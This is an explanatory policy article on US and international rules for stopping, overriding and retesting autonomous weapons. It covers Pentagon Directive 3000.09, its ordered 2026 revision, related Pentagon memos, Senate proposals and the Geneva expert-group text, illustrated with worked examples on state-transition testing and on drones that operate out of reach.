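The main American rules on stopping and updating autonomous weapons are in Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon policy that also supplies the usual definitions of these weapons. The Pentagon issued it in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. In June 2026 President Trump ordered another revision. International rules are less advanced. Diplomats in Geneva agreed on the elements of a text in September 2026, but not on whether it should be legally binding.

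### What the directive requires of a stop

The U.S. Department of Defense directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not specify when. A commander who chooses the time, place and type of target before launch might satisfy the rule without being able to intervene later. The directive therefore does not require an override for every autonomous weapon. Operator-supervised weapons must have one, but the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon also covers weapons that nobody can call back.

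The most important rule for a weapon that nobody can recall is that it must end an attack, or get new input, if it cannot stay within the intended time and area. The rule also covers other limits that suit the mission, so a commander could set a minimum visibility for a drone that relies on a camera.

The controls must be easy for a trained operator to understand, show the weapon's status, and make clear which actions the operator has to take and which the weapon performs by itself. They must also come with clear procedures for switching functions on and off. In the second Patriot shootdown of 2003, for example, a display reading "will fire when ready" might have kept the tactical director from giving the order that set off the attack.

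The Pentagon's definition of *failure* covers problems caused by jamming, spoofing, decoys, degraded communications and human error as well as broken parts. A manufacturer therefore cannot leave a jammed stop order out of its safety analysis on the grounds that the enemy caused it.

Protection against tampering and hacking has to be "appropriate" to the harm that an unintended attack or an intruder could cause. If 1,000 small, cheap drones share a key, that harm includes what an enemy could do with all of them, so each drone may need more protection than its size and price suggest.

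The directive also incorporates the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, one of which calls for the ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". This principle comes closest to a general override, but it does not require a person to do the deactivating, so a weapon that detects its own fault and shuts down could arguably comply.

### When an update needs new tests

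Before a weapon enters service, tests must show that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. For weapons that use AI, testers must also confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram the algorithms on new data. Rapid reprogramming is a sensible defence against drift, although a fast update channel is also more useful to an enemy who obtains the signing key.

Later changes need "appropriate" testing to make sure they have not weakened critical safety features. Testers must look for new *operating states*. An operating state is a variable, or a set of variables, that describes the weapon's status, such as searching or attacking. The *state transition matrix* describes which states can follow which. For a simple drone it might look like this:

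| From | To Safe | To Search | To Attack | To Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | – | Operator only | Never | Automatic or by order |
| Search | Never | – | Automatic | Automatic or by order |
| Attack | Never | Automatic | – | Automatic or by order |
| Stopped | Technician only | Never | Never | – |

The bottom row works like a factory stop, which lasts until someone resets it.

Suppose an update adds a fifth state, Return, so that a stopped drone flies home instead of falling. Engineers allow the drone to go from Stopped to Return. They also allow it to go from Return to Search when a lost link comes back, because brief jamming should not end a mission. Each change is reasonable, but together they open a new route:

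Stopped → Return → Search → Attack

The drone could now resume an attack that its operator had stopped, without any technician resetting it.

Tests of the Return state alone might miss this, since the drone would still fly home as intended. The directive provides for tailored tests of each new or revised state when the Pentagon's test director calls for them. A change to the matrix "may require" new operational tests of the whole weapon, and in this example it clearly should.

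Engineers can also look for such routes before anyone flies the drone. Five states allow only 20 direct transitions (5 × 4), which one person can check by hand. A weapon with ten on/off status variables has up to 1,024 states and more than a million possible transitions, so engineers would need software to search them.

Retraining the target recogniser might not change the matrix. The drone still goes from Search to Attack when it recognises a target, but it may now mistake buses for targets. The directive therefore also requires monitoring after the weapon enters service, to spot changes in its surroundings, its input data or the way people use it.

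The Government Accountability Office's survey of ten military AI projects suggests this could be a weak point. Besides the three officials who did not know whether monitoring would continue after deployment, four said their projects' requirements did not match the Pentagon's responsible-AI guidelines, KJZZ reported. The division that helps teach those guidelines had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. The guidelines come from a memo and are not binding, and some of the ten projects were tools rather than weapons.

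Senior officials must review a weapon again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those they approved. Because the comparison is with the approved version rather than the latest one, small changes can add up. Twelve updates that each alter the software's decision on 2% of test images could together alter its decision on up to 24%.

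The directive sets no percentage at which a difference becomes substantial. A working group of officials can advise on whether a weapon needs a review when an armed service or another defence agency asks. A service that updates its software every six days has little incentive to ask, particularly since thoroughly retesting frequent updates can require tens of thousands of trials a year.

### Exemptions and the waiver

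An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before it enters service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The head of research joins them for the first decision and the head of acquisition for the second.

Four groups of weapons do not need this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no intended autonomous mode;
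- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or vehicles with people in them against sudden or massed attacks, by attacking equipment such as missiles;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels in the same way;
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as electronic jamming, against equipment.

These weapons still have to meet the directive's rules on design and testing. The directive does not cover mines, unguided munitions, or weapons that an operator steers by hand to the target.

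A drone with target lock would usually count as semi-autonomous and need no senior review, even if jamming prevented anyone from aborting the attack in the last 20 seconds. The exemption for defensive weapons is easier to justify, since a crew under missile attack may have only seconds to react. But it appears to cover a Patriot battery in automatic mode, and the shootdowns of 2003 showed that an operator's formal ability to intervene is a poor substitute for a review of whether the crew can do so in practice.

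When there is an urgent military need, any of the reviewing officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review. The waiver covers only the review, so designers still have to provide the limits and controls, and testers still have to test the weapon. But the senior officials would not have to verify that anyone had done so.

### A rewrite that appears to be late

According to CSIS, a memorandum President Trump signed on 5 June 2026 (NSPM-11) gave the defence secretary 90 days to update the directive and told him to review it every year afterwards. The deadline was 3 September, but as of early December the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version, so the 2023 text seems to remain in force.

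The president's instructions are broad. AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reports that the update has to account for AI's rapidly evolving capabilities and that the Pentagon must adopt AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". A stricter override rule would fit this wording, since an operator's stop order is part of the chain of command, but so would a looser rule that relied on a commander's decision before launch.

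Analysts disagree about how much the definitions need to change. Bondar and Mande of CSIS want the definition of an autonomous weapon to include the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike, even if a separate drone delivers the warhead. Just Security published an argument for updating the existing definitions without overhauling them.

This affects which changes require retesting. Suppose a computer at headquarters picks targets and sends them to 200 drones. If the Pentagon treats each drone as the weapon and the computer as an ordinary planning tool, a new version of the planning software might not trigger the directive's tests, although it could change what all 200 drones attack. Counting the software as part of the weapon would fix this, but it could also bring many routine software updates under rules that the Pentagon wrote for missiles and guns.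 The new text would therefore need to distinguish changes that affect targeting from those that do not.

### The case for moving faster

The Pentagon's other recent policies favour speed. Its targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, envisions systems in which AI starts an action and people monitor it. The doctrine suggests that the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV. The doctrine also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a person is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself.

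If people move from starting attacks to monitoring them, they can prevent a mistake only by stopping the attack in time, so the override would matter more than it does now.

Defense Secretary Hegseth argued most directly for speed in a memo of 28 September on weapons that shoot down drones. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, commanders should weigh both the risk of delay and the risk of using the weapon. Lawyers should finish reviewing such a weapon within ten days of receiving the information they need. If tests indicate a low or manageable risk, officials will issue interim approvals. The services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates a new risk.

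Delay really can cost lives. Suppose a new defence would prevent 0.2 casualties a week at a base under drone attack. Tests have a 10% chance of finding a flaw that would otherwise cause 15 casualties:

expected casualties that testing prevents = 0.1 × 15 = 1.5

expected casualties during a ten-week test = 10 × 0.2 = 2

expected casualties during a two-week test = 2 × 0.2 = 0.4

With these figures, commanders should use the weapon before a ten-week test is over, but should wait for a two-week test to finish. This supports Hegseth's view that delay is a risk, but it also supports hiring more testers, and the Pentagon has instead cut its central test office. The rule against repeated reviews works well for a gun that stays the same, but if developers retrain the gun's recogniser every fortnight, how well the rule works depends on who decides whether a change is material.

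Hegseth has also proposed a new Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the military's adoption of drones and robots. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of 30 November set 7 January as the deadline for nominating the command's leader and 1 October 2027 as the date for its initial operational capability.

### What Congress may add

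Congress could turn some of these policies into law, and a defence secretary could not then waive or rewrite them alone. In the summer of 2026 a Senate committee approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). The Senate's defence bill for 2027 covers human intervention, manual control under jamming, record-keeping and a repository of incidents.

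Records and a shared repository would supply information that is now missing. In 2003, for example, a Patriot battalion's data recorders were broken. A repository could let engineers working on one drone boat learn that another company's boat had gone into autonomous mode while under tow.

Manual control under jamming is much harder to require, because neither radio nor fibre-optic cable can guarantee it everywhere. An absolute requirement would rule out many weapons, including some that are safe enough in the open ocean. If the final law requires manual control only "to the maximum extent practicable", a manufacturer could comply with a link that fails in the last kilometre. The requirement's effect would then depend on who decides what is practicable and whether the manufacturer must prove by testing that it could not do better.

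The Senate committee's bill would also create a robotics command much like the one Hegseth proposed. According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the command would have its own budget and the authority to run its own operational tests. That would probably save time, but the people who want a weapon soon would also be in charge of testing it, whereas American missile ranges keep those roles separate.

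The House bill has no matching provision for such a command, and in October it was still unclear whether the final law would include one. Vincent reported that the November memo gave officials until 31 December to discuss the new command's powers with Congress, and that it said the defence secretary could delegate his existing authority if no legislation came.

### The text from Geneva

The international negotiations take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which also contains the protocol on land mines. A group of government experts spent three years on the elements of a possible instrument. Its draft of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), takes its name from the English initials for that group and for lethal autonomous weapons systems. It provided that states should:

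- make sure the weapon can be deactivated "in a timely manner and/or" can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself;
- limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks the weapon can make by itself;
- make sure the weapon cannot significantly change its own mission limits without a person, for example by learning during the mission;
- keep it within a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects.

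The "and/or" in the first measure would let a state comply with a timer and no remote stop, as the delegates of 1907 allowed for drifting mines. The draft also did not define "timely".

A limit on the number of attacks is a useful addition to limits on time and area because it caps the damage even if the clock or navigation fails. The limit should cover the whole operation as well as each drone, because 50 drones limited to one attack each can still make 50 wrong attacks if they share a flaw.

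The draft called on states to review any later modification that significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects or attacks targets. This review covered the weapon's compliance with the law of war and did not repeat the technical tests, although the draft separately called for testing with realistic simulations.

The experts changed the text before adopting it by consensus on 4 September 2026. The United States and Russia had several safeguards removed, according to a Washington Post report retold in UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*. One would have required a person to verify a target that AI had identified before the weapon attacked it. The requirements that weapons work "predictably" and "reliably" were also removed.

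A strict requirement that people verify every target would have ruled out any weapon that chooses its own targets after losing contact, and possibly fast ship defences too, so it is easy to see why states that want such weapons opposed it. Removing "reliably" is harder to defend, because an army gains nothing from an unreliable weapon. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said that the final text still required people to be able to understand a weapon's use and expected effects in different circumstances. His remarks appear in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, an automatic transcript of a meeting held a week after the adoption. At the same meeting, Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute.

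Hours before the adoption, the chair said that whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends on what it "is capable of" doing, not on its purpose or main function, according to the United Nations transcript of that session. The American directive instead classifies a weapon by how the Pentagon intends to use it. A drone whose software could choose targets, but whose owner plans always to have an operator choose them, would be autonomous under the chair's test and could be semi-autonomous under the directive. The chair's test is stricter and makes more sense if a small software change is enough to remove the operator.

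Turkey stated for the record that the text created no new legal obligations. It said references to control and human judgment should not be read as requiring constant, direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. It also opposed using the group's work as the basis for a binding treaty.

### Two more years of talks

The convention's member states met in November 2026 to decide what to do with the experts' text. Early on 21 November, they gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, but they did not agree to negotiate a treaty. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said a binding instrument was "still open", according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

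By August, over 70 states, including 66 members of the convention, had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), which campaigns for a treaty. Brazil, Austria and five other countries then formally proposed negotiating a binding instrument. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal, according to a Reuters report summarized in Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a mandate.

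Russia had given its reasons in September. It argued that the existing law of war already fully covers these weapons, that there was no convincing case for more restrictions, and that each state should choose its own form of human control. It also claimed that autonomous weapons could reduce harm. Existing law does forbid attacks on civilians with any weapon, but it does not specify what a drone should do when its link fails. And if each state chooses its own form of control, even a very weak form will qualify.

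Before states reached their compromise in November, Austria warned that another mandate merely to discuss the subject would not settle the remaining disputes. The mandate they agreed on is somewhat stronger, because it calls for an instrument, but the states that blocked negotiations can also block the result.

The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the outcome. It wants a binding treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and that restricts the rest, Anews reported. It also pointed to an October resolution of a UN General Assembly committee, in which 163 states called for negotiations on an instrument. Supporters could move the negotiations to the General Assembly, which can act by majority vote. Russia, which calls other forums counterproductive, fears such a move. A treaty made without the main military powers would not bind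 them unless they joined it.

### A weapon that nobody can reach

The drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 reportedly had no antenna. A hypothetical American drone, also without an antenna, searches a square area of 25 square kilometres for one model of rocket launcher, makes at most one attack and disarms itself after 20 minutes. It is an autonomous weapon under the directive because a model of launcher is a type of target, not a specific group that an operator has selected.

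| Rule | Result for a drone without a receiver |
|---|---|
| Directive: end the attack at the limit or get new input | It can comply only by ending the attack |
| Directive: clear procedures for deactivation | People can use them only before launch |
| Directive: deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways | It complies only if detecting its own faults is enough |
| Directive: exemption for operator-supervised defence | It does not qualify, so it needs senior review |
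| December 2025 UN draft: timely deactivation "and/or" a self-destruct or similar mechanism | It can comply with a timer |
| December 2025 UN draft: limits on targets, time, area and number of attacks | It can comply |

The drone could therefore comply with nearly every rule even if no one could stop it. If a reason to stop, such as a ceasefire, arises at a random moment in the search, the drone will keep searching for another ten minutes on average. Limiting the search to five minutes would cut this average to two and a half minutes. But a drone flying at 25 metres per second and scanning a strip one kilometre wide would cover only 7.5 of the 25 square kilometres in five minutes.

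Spoofed satellite signals could also defeat the area limit, and without a link the drone cannot get its position from an operator. The time limit is more dependable because the clock is harder for an enemy to tamper with. A designer could make the time limit short enough that the drone disarms before it can reach the nearest town.

Retesting is a problem too, because such a drone gives its owner almost no evidence of drift. To meet the directive's monitoring rule, the owner would have to fly some of the drones unarmed over the same kind of terrain, recover them and check what they would have attacked.

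Neither the directive nor the UN draft sets a maximum time a weapon may operate out of reach, or a maximum failure rate for the mechanism that ends its mission. The protocol on land mines sets both for scattered anti-personnel mines, and negotiators could set similar limits for drones by 2028. A single time limit would not suit both a torpedo in the open ocean and a drone over a city, so negotiators would probably need different limits for different places.
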